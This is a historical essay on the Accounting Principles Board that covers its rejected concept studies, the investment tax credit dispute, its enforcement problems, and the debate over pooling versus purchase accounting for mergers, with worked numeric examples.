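Moonitz did not start from a purpose. He agreed that accounting had to be useful, but he thought that anyone who made usefulness the test would first have to answer "useful to whom? and for what purpose?" and might end up writing principles for one special interest. He also rejected fairness as a starting point, because people would need a further standard to apply it. Spacek thought fairness was the only postulate accountants needed, and he had wanted his proposed accounting court to judge principles partly by it. Moonitz had good reasons to avoid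 both ideas, but without a purpose it is hard to say why a company should use one of the three kinds of price rather than another.

### What the principles would have changed

Moonitz and his Berkeley colleague Robert Sprouse did choose among the prices in the second study, *A Tentative Set of Broad Accounting Principles for Business Enterprises* (Sprouse and Moonitz, 1962). They proposed that companies value most inventories at current replacement cost and report any gain or loss from a change in that cost separately from profit on sales.

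Take the firm that bought 100 units at $10 and 100 more at $14, then sold 100 at $20. If it made its sales after the cost had risen to $14, and the cost stayed there until the end of the year, its accounts would look like this:

| | FIFO | LIFO | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of the units sold | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Profit on sales | $1,000 | $600 | $600 |
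| Gain from the higher replacement cost | not shown | not shown | $400 |
| **Total profit** | **$1,000** | **$600** | **$1,000** |
| Unsold units on the balance sheet | $1,400 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

This method produces both the $600 figure that supporters of LIFO want and the up-to-date balance sheet that supporters of FIFO want. An investor can see that $400 of the $1,000 came from a price increase, which may not happen again. Sprouse and Moonitz said they had accepted the main argument for LIFO, that current costs should be set against current sales, and extended it to goods still in the warehouse.

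But if the replacement cost rose to $15 by the end of the year, the firm would report another $100 of profit on 100 units it had not sold. This broke the first of the five principles of 1932, which required a company to wait for a sale before counting a profit. The proposals went further for goods with a ready market and a known price. A mining company, for example, would record revenue when it produced the metal.

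Sprouse and Moonitz also wanted companies to adjust the cost of plant and equipment for general inflation. Companies would restate these assets at replacement cost after an event such as a merger, and perhaps every five years otherwise. The SEC had spent more than 20 years stopping companies from writing up their assets, so the proposal was bound to meet opposition.

### "Too radically different"

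The Board responded on April 13, 1962, before the second study came out, in a statement printed at the front of that study. The Board called the two studies a valuable contribution to accounting thought but "too radically different from present generally accepted accounting principles" to accept at that time. It said it would wait for people's reactions before taking further action.

Some of those reactions had already appeared at the back of the study, where nine of the Board's advisers on the project commented. Zeff describes eight of their responses as between tepid and dismissive. Andrew Barr, the SEC's chief accountant, warned that applying the principles indiscriminately could produce "false and misleading financial statements". Oscar Gellein, of Haskins & Sells, thought accountants should test whether a theory was practical before anyone asked the public to judge it. Carman Blough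 wrote "Shades of the 1920s!" about the idea of restating plant at replacement cost, and noted that nobody had ever tried some of the proposals.

Arthur Cannon, an insurance executive and former accounting professor, was the enthusiast. His company had just made a loan for a shopping center in San Jose. The owner had bought the land as a farm for $8,000 about 15 years earlier, and an appraiser now valued it at $300,000. Conventional accounts would show the land at $8,000, or at $16,000 if adjusted for inflation, since prices in general had roughly doubled. Cannon thought neither figure would help a lender much in judging the owner's financial condition.

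Cannon and Blough were continuing the old committee's argument over historical cost and current values, and the postulates could not settle it. Under one postulate, accountants were to record changes only when they could measure them objectively. Sprouse and Moonitz thought replacement costs could often be measured objectively, but Blough thought some of the methods they proposed were open to distortion.

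Zeff thinks the two sides also understood the assignment differently. Moonitz and Sprouse believed they were supposed to argue for a sound approach to financial reporting. Most of the Board's members, and other leaders of the profession, expected research to justify what accountants already did.

### A list of what companies do

Grady had proposed something closer to that in his comments on the second study. The Institute commissioned him to compile the principles implicit in current practice and published the result in 1965 as Accounting Research Study No. 7, *Inventory of Generally Accepted Accounting Principles for Business Enterprises*. The study was popular abroad, where people saw it as an authoritative guide to American practice. But Wheat and colleagues point out that practice was sometimes inconsistent, so the principles Grady compiled from it were too.

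Grady's list, like the survey the Institute published in 1938, showed which methods companies used, but not which was best. Popularity was a poor guide, since a company might have chosen LIFO just to save tax.

Blough's better argument for relying on practice was that experience shows what works. He thought too many businesses had gone bankrupt after counting profits they had not yet made. That is a good reason to be wary of an untried method, but it is less useful for choosing between methods that have both been around for decades, as FIFO and LIFO had. Storey argued in 1964 that the old committee's bulletins had created this situation by driving out many bad practices while leaving accountants with a "superabundance" of acceptable ones.

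Grady did not really want his list to settle such questions. One of the basic concepts he found in practice was "diversity in accounting among independent entities", which he said kept the goal of comparability within realistic limits. A company could therefore cite the list to defend using a different method from the one a similar company used.

Also in 1965, an Institute committee under J. S. Seidman told the Board that auditors still had no official benchmark for the principles they cited in their audit opinions. The committee asked the Board to state the concepts that practices should conform to. Zeff reports that the Board worked on this for five years and had great difficulty agreeing on what accounting ought to be. The Board had planned to issue an Opinion, which carried more authority, but in October 1970 it instead issued Statement No. 4, which companies could ignore.

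The Board described Statement No. 4 as "primarily descriptive, not prescriptive", and acknowledged that nobody had formally derived the accepted principles from the objectives of accounting. George Catlett, of Arthur Andersen, dissented because he thought the statement gave no guidance for the future. Even Philip Defliese, the Board's chairman in 1972, regarded it as an important step but no more.

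### The research falls behind

In 1971 the Institute asked a group led by Francis Wheat, a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, to examine how the profession set accounting principles. Wheat's group reviewed the research program and concluded that they could not call it "a striking success" by any standard. The Institute had authorized 24 studies between September 1959 and August 1967, and none after that. By the end of 1971 it had published 11 and abandoned three. The other ten were still unfinished.

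| Author | Studies completed | Average time from appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | 3 | 22 months |
| Academics | 5 | 39 months |
| Practicing accountants | 3 | 48 months |

With so few studies, one unusual case can change an average substantially. If one very slow academic study and one quick practitioner study are excluded, academics averaged 29 months and practitioners 62. The staff were not reliably fast, since their unfinished projects had already taken an average of 66 months.

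Wheat and colleagues mainly blamed divided attention. Academics had classes to teach, practitioners had clients, and the research staff had recently been spending 30 to 40 percent of its effort on drafting and other routine work for the Board. Some projects also started late. For example, the Institute took 26 months to find an author for a study of inventory pricing.

The Board increasingly issued Opinions without waiting for research. Wheat and colleagues found that published studies preceded five of its seven major Opinions through 1968, but only three of the eight it issued from 1969 to 1971. One of those three Opinions relied on a study that was more than nine years old. In early 1972, the Board's agenda had 12 items that seemed to need a study, and only two were going to have one.

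The two studies that everything else was supposed to rest on came out within three years of the Board's founding, and the Board rejected them. Wheat and colleagues found that it also acted against the advice of its published studies in several other cases. They thought the Board might have been more effective if its researchers had been more productive. That may be true of some individual Opinions, but it does not explain why the plan as a whole failed.

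### Would better concepts have helped?

Spacek and the Seidman committee thought the profession's basic problem was a lack of agreed concepts. Without them, a board that prefers one method to another has trouble explaining why, and little stops it from deciding the next case on different grounds. Storey noted that the old committee's one-off solutions had rarely lasted and that it kept having to reconsider the same problems.

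Another explanation is that the board members' interests would have defeated any set of concepts. Storey wrote that practicing accountants were "understandably reluctant" to condemn methods that their clients used and that they themselves had approved. A concept strong enough to rule out LIFO would have forced many auditors to tell clients that their accounts were wrong, and it would have needed two-thirds of the votes on a board made up largely of auditors.

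The Board's handling of inflation supports this second explanation. In 1961 it agreed that accountants could not realistically ignore changes in the value of the dollar, so it had already accepted the idea behind Moonitz's stable-unit postulate. It authorized a study that April but did not issue a pronouncement until June 1969. This too was only a Statement, so companies were not required to act on the premise the members had agreed on.

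Clients' interests explain only part of the reaction to Sprouse and Moonitz. Barr worked for the SEC and Blough for the Institute, so neither had clients to protect, yet they were among the sternest critics. They objected because they cared more about preventing misleading accounts than about giving investors current values. Even a board with no clients would have had to choose between these aims.

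Storey observes that in the 1930s and 1940s the American Accounting Association, the professors' organization, worked from general concepts while the Institute worked case by case, yet they reached surprisingly similar conclusions. He attributes this to a shared view of accounting as a way of allocating historical costs to different years. Because they agreed on what accounting was for, it made little difference which method they used to reach particular rules. By 1962 Moonitz and Barr no longer shared such a view.

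The evidence therefore favors the second explanation, provided that "interests" includes honest disagreements about the purpose of accounts as well as loyalty to clients. Concepts might have made the Board more consistent, but only after its members had decided whom the accounts should serve and what those readers needed most. A committee of professors began to answer these questions in 1966, when it defined accounting by its usefulness to people making decisions. The professors could agree more easily than the Board, partly because they did not have to apply their definition to anyone's accounts.

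Wheat and colleagues thought the long debate about fundamental concepts might have produced "more heat than light". They believed accounting rests on conventions that people design to meet chosen objectives, rather than on anything like the laws of physics. In 1971 the Institute had asked a separate group under Robert Trueblood, a former Board member, to work out what those objectives should be. The FASB later drew on the group's report for its own conceptual framework.

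## Why could the Accounting Principles Board not enforce its own Opinions?

The Accounting Principles Board could not punish anyone for ignoring its Opinions. Auditors usually followed them anyway. Wheat and colleagues found few exceptions among accountants whose clients filed with the SEC, however fiercely they had argued beforehand. But when important people objected to an Opinion, the Board needed help from others. The Institute could discipline auditors who approved departures from the Opinion, the SEC could reject the accounts of companies that departed from it, and Congress could choose not to intervene. The Board lost three times in a dispute over a tax credit that began in 1962 because it lacked this help.

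### One tax credit, two profits

The Kennedy administration wanted companies to buy more equipment, and the Revenue Act of 1962 gave them a tax credit for doing so, worth 7 percent of the cost in most industries. A company that bought a $1 million machine could take $70,000 off its tax bill.

Suppose the machine lasts ten years, and the company earns $200,000 a year apart from the credit. It can add the whole $70,000 to its first year's profit, or it can add $7,000 a year for ten years. (This leaves aside a complication in the 1962 law about the machine's cost for tax purposes.)

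| | Credit taken at once | Credit spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in year 1 | $270,000 | $207,000 |
| Profit in each of years 2 to 10 | $200,000 | $207,000 |
| Ten-year total | $2,070,000 | $2,070,000 |
| Tax saved in year 1 | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The company's first-year profit is 30 percent higher if it takes the credit at once than if it spreads it over ten years, though its cash is the same either way. The gap lasts longer if the company buys a similar machine every year. Taking each credit at once then adds $70,000 to profit every year, while spreading the credits adds $7,000 in the first year, $14,000 in the second, and reaches $70,000 only in the tenth.

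Supporters of spreading the credit argue that it works like a discount on the machine. If the seller had cut the price by $70,000, the company would have recorded the machine at $930,000 and charged $93,000 a year in depreciation instead of $100,000. It would not have reported the discount as profit in the year it bought the machine. Taking the credit at once also lets a company raise its profit in a bad year by buying equipment in December. The terms of the credit gave this side some support too, because a company partly earned the credit by keeping the machine. The Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of Congress, explains that a company could have to give back some of the credit if it disposed of the equipment too early.

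The argument for taking the credit at once is that it is a tax cut. The company owes $70,000 less tax this year. When Congress lowers the tax rate, companies report the benefit in the year the lower rate applies, and the credit in effect lowered the rate for companies that invested. Spreading the credit makes this year's profit look as if the company had paid tax it did not pay.

Spreading seems better to me only if profit should come from using equipment rather than buying it, and accountants had not agreed on that. Sprouse and Vagts point out in *The Accounting Principles Board and Differences and Inconsistencies in Accounting Practice* that the Board had to decide the question without settled concepts of income, assets or liabilities. Robert Sprouse had some reason to stress this, because he had co-written one of the two studies of basic concepts that the Board had just rejected. But the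 two sides did disagree about these concepts.

Many people in business and government argued instead that companies would invest less if they could not show the benefit in their profits right away. Since the tax saving was the same under both methods, this would be true only if managers or investors cared about the reported figure for its own sake, which they may well have. Even then, the argument is about how to stimulate investment and does not help decide which figure describes the company better.

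### Four large firms dissent

The credit became law on October 16, 1962, and applied to equipment that companies had bought that year, so they needed guidance before they closed their books. The Board published an exposure draft (a proposed Opinion for comment) on November 1. In December it issued Opinion No. 2, in which it told companies to spread the credit.

The Board passed the Opinion by 14 votes to 6, and one fewer vote in favor would have defeated it. Sprouse and Vagts report that the eight largest audit firms split four to four. The other two dissenters were an insurance executive and an executive of U.S. Steel. Three of the four dissenting firms then announced they would not follow the Opinion, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*.

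The SEC had not fully supported the Board. While the Board was still deliberating, the SEC's chief accountant, Andrew Barr, made it known that he preferred to recognize the benefit immediately. The commissioners then heard arguments about whether to back the Board's method as the only acceptable one. On January 10, 1963, they announced in *Accounting Series Release No. 096* (1963) that they would also accept an alternative.

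*Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements* (Barr, 1963) shows that this permission was narrower than the right to take the whole credit at once, as people often describe it. Under the 1962 law, a company had to subtract the credit from the machine's cost when it calculated depreciation for tax. In the example, the company would lose $70,000 of future deductions, which would cost it $36,400 at the 52 percent tax rate and leave it with $33,600, or 48 percent of the credit. Under what accountants called the 48-52 percent method, it added the $33,600 to its profit at once and set the rest aside for the later tax. Its first-year profit would be $233,600, compared with about $203,400 if it spread the benefit. The SEC and the Board agreed that only regulated companies, such as utilities, could take the full credit at once.

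Congress dropped the subtraction in the Revenue Act of 1964. A company could then keep the whole $70,000, so people who saw the credit as a tax cut had no reason to hold any of it back.

The SEC's decision was consistent with its 1938 policy of accepting any method that had "substantial authoritative support", unless the SEC had published a position against that method. Four of the eight largest audit firms favored this method, so it almost certainly had enough support. But the SEC could have published a position against it, as it had done on deferred tax in 1960.

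Barr warned that auditors who accepted the 48-52 percent method had to justify doing so and consider whether to qualify their opinions. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states an exception to the usual assurance that the accounts are fair and follow accepted principles. By June 1963, Barr knew of only one auditor who had qualified an opinion over the credit.

In March 1964 the Board gave in and declared in Opinion No. 4 that spreading was still preferable but that the alternative was also acceptable, because Opinion No. 2 had not won enough acceptance to be effective. In a dissent quoted by the SEC Historical Society, Leonard Spacek complained that neither the Board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors, and that the Board had approved accounting "of the type that precipitated the 1929 financial crisis". The evidence that accounting caused the crash is weak, but his first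 complaint was fair, because the Board had not explained why investors would be better off with two methods.

Sprouse and Vagts thought the SEC had "sapped" Opinion No. 2 of its strength, while the SEC Historical Society believes the dissenting firms crippled it from the start. The firms rejected it first, but the SEC's decision was probably more important. If the SEC had refused to accept the other method, the firms' publicly traded clients would have had to spread the credit, whatever their auditors thought.

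The Board may have changed more companies' reports with a recommendation that the New York Stock Exchange supported than with a requirement that the SEC did not support. In October 1963, Opinion No. 3 recommended, but did not require, that companies publish a statement showing where their funds had come from and how they had used them. The exchange's president sent copies of the Opinion to listed companies and urged them to comply. Sprouse and Vagts think it reasonable to assume that more companies then published the statement. This was an easier test of the Board's influence, though, because many companies already published one and it did not change any company's profit.

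### Who decides what has support?

The Institute's code of ethics already let it discipline an auditor who failed to point out a material departure from generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). But no rule equated GAAP with the Board's Opinions, so an auditor could ignore an Opinion and still claim to be following GAAP.

In April 1963 the Board considered asking for its Opinions to count as GAAP, but decided against it. In June it voted 11 to 8 for a milder proposal, under which auditors would report departures from Opinions as well as departures from GAAP. The Institute's Executive Committee objected that this would create two sets of standards. It voted 8 to 3 for a stronger proposal that would have made an Opinion the only accepted principle on its subject unless the Institute's governing council rescinded it.

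The Executive Committee set out this proposal in a special report in March 1964, but most of the council found it too restrictive. They agreed only that auditors should disclose material departures from Opinions, and a committee under J. S. Seidman worked out the details. The council adopted its recommendations unanimously on October 2, 1964, and sent them to members in a Special Bulletin. The main points were:

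- Generally accepted accounting principles are those with substantial authoritative support.
- The Board's Opinions constitute such support.
- A principle that differs from an Opinion can have such support too.

If a client departed from an Opinion, the auditor had to decide whether the client's method had substantial authoritative support. If it did, the auditor could give a clean opinion, as long as the accounts or the audit report disclosed the departure and, where practicable, its effect on the figures.

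This test was circular. Paul Grady's 1965 inventory of accounting principles listed common business practice and the opinions of practicing accountants among the sources of authoritative support. So an auditor could approve a method because other companies used it, and those companies could be using it because their auditors had approved it. If the bulletin had existed in 1962, an auditor could have cited the four large firms that dissented from Opinion No. 2 as support for the method those firms preferred, so each firm that rejected an Opinion would have made it easier for others to reject it.

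Sprouse and Vagts, one of whom was a law professor, compared this with the way courts treat custom. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand found that coastal ships should carry radios, even though many did not. A court can rule that a common practice isn't good enough, and lower courts have to follow its ruling. Sprouse and Vagts observe that once the Supreme Court of Nebraska has ruled on a question, Nebraska has only one rule. They were answering accountants who defended variety in accounting by comparing it to the common law, which judges develop one case at a time. In accounting, several rules remained available for the same question, and the people choosing among them had a stake in the result.

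The bulletin had some value for investors. If a company reported $270,000 and disclosed that the Board's method would have reduced this by $63,000, a reader could work out the comparable figure of $207,000. Wheat and colleagues found that companies rarely made such disclosures. This may be because most companies followed the Opinions, but possibly also because some auditors let departures go undisclosed.

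The bulletin also gave the Board a reason to become more permissive. The council had also applied the disclosure requirement to the old committee's bulletins, and asked the Board to review them by the end of 1965. In Opinion No. 6, the Board resolved conflicts between those older bulletins and current practice mostly by accepting the practice. For example, it allowed all three ways of treating leftover bond discount, including the one the old committee had rejected.

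The SEC could impose a single answer when it wanted one. *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965* (Zeff, 2007) describes a dispute over where companies should show deferred tax from installment sales on the balance sheet. The Board backed down from a proposed change, and the SEC overruled it. In 1969, however, the SEC's chief accountant was responsible, according to Zeff, for demoting the Board's planned Opinion on inflation to a nonbinding Statement.

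The Institute still had no penalty for auditors who ignored the Special Bulletin. It called a failure to disclose a departure "substandard reporting", but did not treat it as a breach of ethics. In 1965 Seidman's committee recommended introducing an ethics rule once auditors had had about three years to get used to the new requirement. The council approved the rule in 1969, but it narrowly missed the two-thirds majority it needed in a mail ballot of members. The rule would have disciplined auditors only for failing to disclose departures and would not have required anyone to follow an Opinion, but a large minority still would not accept it.

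### Congress guarantees a choice

When the investment credit came back in 1967, the Board tried to return to a single method and gave up again. It had made this harder for itself in 1964. Under the Special Bulletin, an auditor who disagreed with a new Opinion on the credit could have cited Opinion No. 4 and the SEC's 1963 release as authoritative support for the other method, and the Institute had no ethics rule to stop him.

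Congress ended the credit in 1969 and in 1971 decided to restore it. The Board drafted another Opinion that required spreading, based on the bill the House passed on October 6. The Senate then added a clause on accounting, which the House accepted with changes.

The U.S. Congress' *Revenue Act of 1971* (1971), which became law on December 10, barred anyone from requiring a company to use a particular method of accounting for the investment tax credit in its reports to a federal agency, or in financial reports subject to an agency's jurisdiction. The company had to disclose its method and keep using it unless the Treasury agreed to a change. This closely resembled the scheme that George O. May's committee had proposed to the stock exchange in 1932, but it applied to only one item and put the tax authorities in charge of consistency.

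The Joint Committee on Taxation gave the case for each method in a few sentences, but its main reason for the clause was economic. Congress wanted the credit to have "as great a stimulative effect on the economy as possible", and believed that reported profits could affect the recovery. It was willing to require a single method where that suited its tax policy better. Some regulated utilities could get the credit only if they spread its benefit over the life of the equipment when they set their rates, and they generally had to report it to shareholders in the same way. Congress wanted investors in these companies to get at least some of the benefit, rather than let regulators pass it all on to customers at once.

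The SEC could not have rescued the Board in 1971, because the clause applied "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and so overrode the agency's own power over accounting methods. In 1963 the Board had lacked support from the SEC and from half of the largest firms, but in 1971 it could have lost even with their support.

Charles Horngren, a professor who served on the Board for five years, complained in 1972 that its relationship with the SEC was like that of lower management with top management. He thought critics were unfair to call the Board timid, because its real problem was that it had "no assurance of support from the SEC". John Burton, by then the SEC's chief accountant, replied that the relationship was a partnership. Zeff suggests that Burton may have been thinking of the new FASB. Horngren's description fits 1963 better than Burton's, but it leaves out the firms that had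 partners on the Board and still refused to follow its decision.

### Rule 203

The Institute's members finally accepted a binding ethics rule in 1973. Under Rule 203, an auditor could not state that accounts conformed to GAAP if they departed materially from an Opinion, unless he could show that unusual circumstances made the departure necessary for a fair presentation. He then had to describe the departure, give its approximate effects if practicable, and explain why following the Opinion would not have produced a fair presentation.

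This removed the circular test, because an auditor could no longer justify a departure by pointing to other companies or large audit firms that used the same method. He had to find something unusual about the client, which would be difficult if the client had bought a machine and received the same credit as everyone else.

However, Rule 203 might not have made companies follow Opinion No. 2. The dissenting audit firms would have had to follow the Opinion, qualify their audit opinions or risk discipline. But the SEC had already announced that it would accept suitably qualified opinions from auditors whose clients used the other method. Companies could therefore have kept reporting higher profits if they accepted a qualified opinion. Some would probably have avoided the qualification, especially if they were about to sell shares, while others might have accepted it once several large competitors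 had one too.

SEC support would have done more, because companies that filed with the agency would have had to change their accounts even without an ethics rule. Private companies would still have been outside the SEC's reach, so the profession's discipline mattered more for them.

Wheat and colleagues had recommended that Rule 203 also cover the standards of the body they proposed as the Board's replacement. The members adopted the rule in the year the Board closed, so the FASB got most of the benefit. The SEC also formally endorsed the FASB, which it had never done for the Board.

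## How did the merger boom discredit the Board?

The Board lost the fight over the investment credit because it could not make companies follow its rule. It had trouble even agreeing on a rule for mergers. It took more than ten years to issue an Opinion on how to account for them, and by then the merger boom was ending. In the six months before issuing it, the Board weakened its proposal twice while companies and a large audit firm attacked it.

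### Two ways to record a merger

Suppose a company takes over a smaller firm by giving the firm's owners new shares worth $100 million. The firm's books show net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $30 million. Their fair value is $50 million, because the firm has land that it bought for $5 million and could now sell for $25 million.

Under the purchase method, the buyer records the firm at the $100 million it paid. It assigns $50 million to the net assets and records the other $50 million, which it can't trace to any particular asset, as goodwill. If it writes the goodwill off evenly over 40 years, its profit falls by $1.25 million a year.

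Pooling of interests treats a merger as two groups of shareholders combining their companies and sharing ownership of the whole, rather than as a purchase. The accountant therefore adds the two sets of books together and records the acquired firm at its book value of $30 million. The $100 million price does not appear on the balance sheet.

| | Pooling | Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets recorded | $30 million | $100 million |
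| Goodwill included | none | $50 million |
| Yearly write-off of goodwill | none | $1.25 million |
| Profit if the buyer sells the land for $25 million | $20 million | none |

In the last row, the buyer paid the current value for the land, but under pooling the land stayed on the books at its old cost. The buyer could sell it the next month and report a $20 million gain.

This was useful to conglomerates, which bought businesses in unrelated industries and whose share prices depended on rising earnings per share. An article in Financial History (2026) describes how conglomerates used their highly priced shares to buy companies with lower-priced ones. Suppose the buyer in the example earns $20 million a year on 10 million shares, or $2.00 a share, and its shares trade at $40. It issues 2.5 million shares to buy the other company, which earns $10 million a year. The combined company earns $30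 million on 12.5 million shares, or $2.40 a share. Earnings per share have risen 20 percent, although neither business has improved.

Most of that increase comes from the difference in share prices, not the accounting. Under the purchase method the figure would still be $2.30. But if the company sold the land, the figure would rise to $4.00 before tax under pooling and stay at $2.30 under the purchase method. If investors mistook the increase for growth, the buyer's shares would stay expensive and it could use them to pay for the next takeover.

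Before 1970, a company that used the purchase method did not have to write off its goodwill. Taussig (1970), in *Combinations, Permutations, and Pooling*, cites a survey in which 45 percent of the companies showing goodwill wrote it off and 55 percent did not. Pooling appealed to a buyer that would not have written off goodwill mainly because it kept the acquired firm's other assets at their low recorded values. This meant less depreciation each year and a bigger profit on any of those assets the buyer sold.

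### How the limits on pooling wore away

The old Committee on Accounting Procedure had tried to restrict pooling in 1950 and again in 1957. In its 1957 bulletin, the committee expected the owners of both companies to keep their stakes, the businesses and their management to continue, and neither company to be clearly dominant. It suggested that a merger was probably a purchase if one side's owners ended up with only 5 to 10 percent of the shares.

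Simpson (1971), in *A Current Accounting Controversy*, describes how these limits eroded. In one pooling the larger company made up 99.7 percent of the total. General Dynamics pooled with Material Service Corporation just after Material Service had bought out 40 percent of its shareholders' equity for cash. Comptometer paid for U.S. Business Forms half in cash and half in shares, then treated the cash half as a purchase and the other half as a pooling. The auditor, the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange all accepted this treatment.

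The Board made matters worse in 1965 when Opinion No. 6 called the bulletin's criteria "illustrative guides and not necessarily literal requirements", which left managers more or less free to choose their accounting method. According to Taussig, companies used pooling for 30 percent of mergers in 1965 and 60 percent in 1968, while the number of mergers more than doubled between 1966 and 1968.

Abraham Briloff, an accounting professor in New York, led the public attack on pooling. In "Dirty Pooling" (1967), he argued that pooling understated the cost of a merger, the value of the acquired assets and the later expense of using them up. Seidler, in *Mergers*, wrote that Briloff condemned pooling "with evangelical fervor" in the financial press. Briloff (1970) also wrote about the subject for lawyers in *Accounting Practices and the Merger Movement*.

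Taussig gives an example of what the critics had in mind. AMK Corporation acquired the meatpacker John Morrell & Co. at the close of business on December 31, 1967. Because AMK used pooling, it reported Morrell's results for all of 1967 as its own. This raised its reported revenue from $41 million to $841 million and its earnings from $1.8 million to $7.0 million. For 1968 it reported earnings of $2.25 a share, up from $1.51. But it had also switched Morrell from LIFO to FIFO, changed its depreciation method and cut its yearly pension charge. Without these changes, earnings would have fallen to $1.26 a share.

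The AMK case is weaker evidence against pooling than it looks. A company that pools restates its earlier years as if the two businesses had always been one company, so an investor who used the restated figures would not have mistaken Morrell's sales for growth. The 1968 changes were more misleading, but AMK could have made them under the purchase method too. Taussig adds that companies had to disclose the effect of such changes in footnotes.

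Critics also claimed that many mergers would not have happened without this kind of accounting. The rise in pooling fits that claim, but pooling would also have risen if the boom had other causes and buyers picked the more flattering method.

### Was anybody buying anything?

Opinion No. 16, the Accounting Principles Board's *Business Combinations* (1970), sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of pooling noted that a company issuing shares pays nothing out, and that both groups of owners are still invested in the same businesses and now share the risks. The purchase method also restates only one company's assets, so if two equal companies merge, one's land appears at today's value and the other's at what it cost decades ago. That is hard to defend if neither really bought the other. The market price of the new shares may also be a poor measure of cost if few people trade them.

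Three Board members, Sidney Davidson, Charles Horngren and J. S. Seidman, thought that "the real abuse is pooling itself". They observed that if the buyer instead sold new shares to the public for $100 million and gave the cash to the firm's owners, it would have to use the purchase method, although it would own the same business and have just as many shares outstanding. They accepted that shares could be hard to value, but the two sides had already valued them when they bargained over how many to exchange.

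This argument is strong when one company is plainly taking over another but weaker when two equals combine, so a limit on the companies' relative size was a sensible compromise. But if exchanging shares leaves both groups of owners in place, it does so whether the smaller group ends up with 40 percent of the company or 4 percent. Most supporters of pooling saw no conceptual basis for any size limit.

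### The size tests

The Institute's research was often slow, but the Board had a study on this subject by 1963. Its author, Arthur Wyatt, found no basis for pooling when independent companies combine. The Board waited for a second study, on goodwill, by George Catlett and Norman Olson. It came out in 1968 and recommended keeping pooling only in rare cases.

Simpson thinks the Board held back because it feared that companies would ignore a strict rule, as they had over the investment credit. It had also spent years persuading banks to report net income in the same way as other companies, and the banks agreed only in 1969. Meanwhile, the SEC was pressing for an Opinion on mergers. Taussig reports that some of its members wanted companies to write off goodwill within five years. In the example, that would cut the buyer's reported profit by $10 million a year, as much as the acquired firm earns.

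According to Simpson, who relied on reports in the *Wall Street Journal*, the Board first considered abolishing pooling. On February 23, 1970 it published an exposure draft, the AICPA's *Proposed APB Opinion* (1970), which would have allowed pooling only if the larger company was no more than three times the size of the smaller. In the example, the buyer's existing shares are worth $400 million and the firm's owners receive $100 million, a ratio of four to one, so the draft would not have allowed pooling. The Board then retreated from this proposal in two steps.

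| Stage | Size limit for pooling | Could the example qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Early discussions | No pooling at all | No |
| February 1970 | Three to one | No |
| June 1970 | Nine to one | Yes |
| August 1970 (final) | None | Yes |

The Financial Executives Institute, which represented companies' finance officers, accused the Board of contradicting itself by endorsing pooling and then adding restrictions that would eliminate more than 95 percent of cases. The executives had an interest in keeping pooling, but they had found the weak point in the size test.

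Arthur Andersen also attacked the draft, warning in a statement it circulated in May that the proposal would injure investors and lead to chaos in financial statements. The firm was probably not defending pooling, because its partner Catlett had just recommended getting rid of most of it. He and Olson had also wanted companies to deduct goodwill from shareholders' equity as soon as they acquired it, whereas the Board was proposing to charge it against profit for up to 40 years. The Board therefore faced opposition from people who disagreed with its reasoning as well as from those who thought it was going too far.

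In the last week of July, the Board dropped the size test to get the two-thirds majority it needed. It also split the draft into Opinion No. 16, which covered mergers, and Opinion No. 17, which required companies to write off goodwill over no more than 40 years. The SEC Historical Society's *Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards Setting* points out that the Board could have issued them as one, but separate Opinions let a member support one and oppose the other.

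Opinion No. 16 passed by 12 votes to 6, the minimum needed. Davidson, Horngren and Seidman dissented because they wanted to abolish pooling. The other three dissenters, Broeker, Burger and Weston, would have kept it for companies close enough in size to share the risks significantly. They agreed that the new criteria were mostly an improvement on current practice, but did not think the Board had solved the problem.

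### What Opinion No. 16 changed

The Opinion was stricter than its drafting history might suggest. Companies could no longer choose between the methods. If a merger met all the Board's conditions, they had to pool; otherwise, they had to use the purchase method for the whole transaction. To pool, the buyer had to issue common shares for at least 90 percent of the other company's voting shares, so Comptometer's half-cash deal would not have qualified. The merged company also could not plan to sell a significant part of the assets within two years, except in the ordinary course of business or to get rid of duplicate facilities.

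This last condition made instant profits harder to arrange, but a buyer could wait two years to sell, or sell assets too small to count as significant. The $100 million price still did not appear on a pooled balance sheet. Opinion No. 17 may even have made pooling more attractive, because companies that used the purchase method now had to write off their goodwill.

Unlike the investment credit rule, Opinion No. 16 had outside support from the start. By October 1970 the New York and American stock exchanges were demanding compliance from companies that applied to list shares for a pooling. But the Opinion came very late. Wheat and colleagues counted 128 months between December 1959, when the Institute authorized the first study, and August 1970, the longest wait for any of the Board's Opinions. Simpson called it about twenty years too late. The stock market had been falling since December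 1968, and shares of Gulf & Western, one of the best-known conglomerates, dropped by 85 percent, according to Financial History. Pooling remained permitted for decades after the Board was gone. *Financial Accounting* (1999), in the Journal of Accountancy, reported that the FASB voted unanimously in April 1999 to eliminate it. Companies could still use it for new mergers until mid-2001, when the FASB's Statement No. 141 prohibited it.

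### Earnings per share and the "cookbook"

Conglomerates could also raise earnings per share by paying for acquisitions with securities that did not count as shares. Taussig gives an example in which a small company earns $2 million on 1 million shares, or $2.00 a share. It takes over a company that earns $30 million, paying with $500 million of bonds at 9 percent interest. After interest and tax, the combined company earns $9.5 million. It still has 1 million shares, so earnings per share rise to $9.50.

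Now suppose the bondholders can exchange their bonds for 12.5 million new shares. If they all did, the company would stop paying interest and earn $32 million, but on 13.5 million shares, or $2.37 per share. An investor who saw only the $9.50 would be badly mistaken about what a share might earn.

In 1966, while the SEC's staff was drafting a rule on the subject, the Board included some broad standards in Opinion No. 9. These left companies and their auditors to judge when a bond was in substance a share. Companies kept inventing what critics called "funny money", securities that gave the holder most of the benefits of a share without counting as one.

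The Board tried again in May 1969 with Opinion No. 15. Companies with complicated securities now had to show two earnings-per-share figures on the income statement. One was based on ordinary shares and the securities closest to them, and the other assumed that every conversion that would reduce earnings per share had taken place. The Board had to specify these calculations in detail to stop companies from designing securities around them. Taussig noted that at some share prices both figures could still leave out a large issue of warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a set price.

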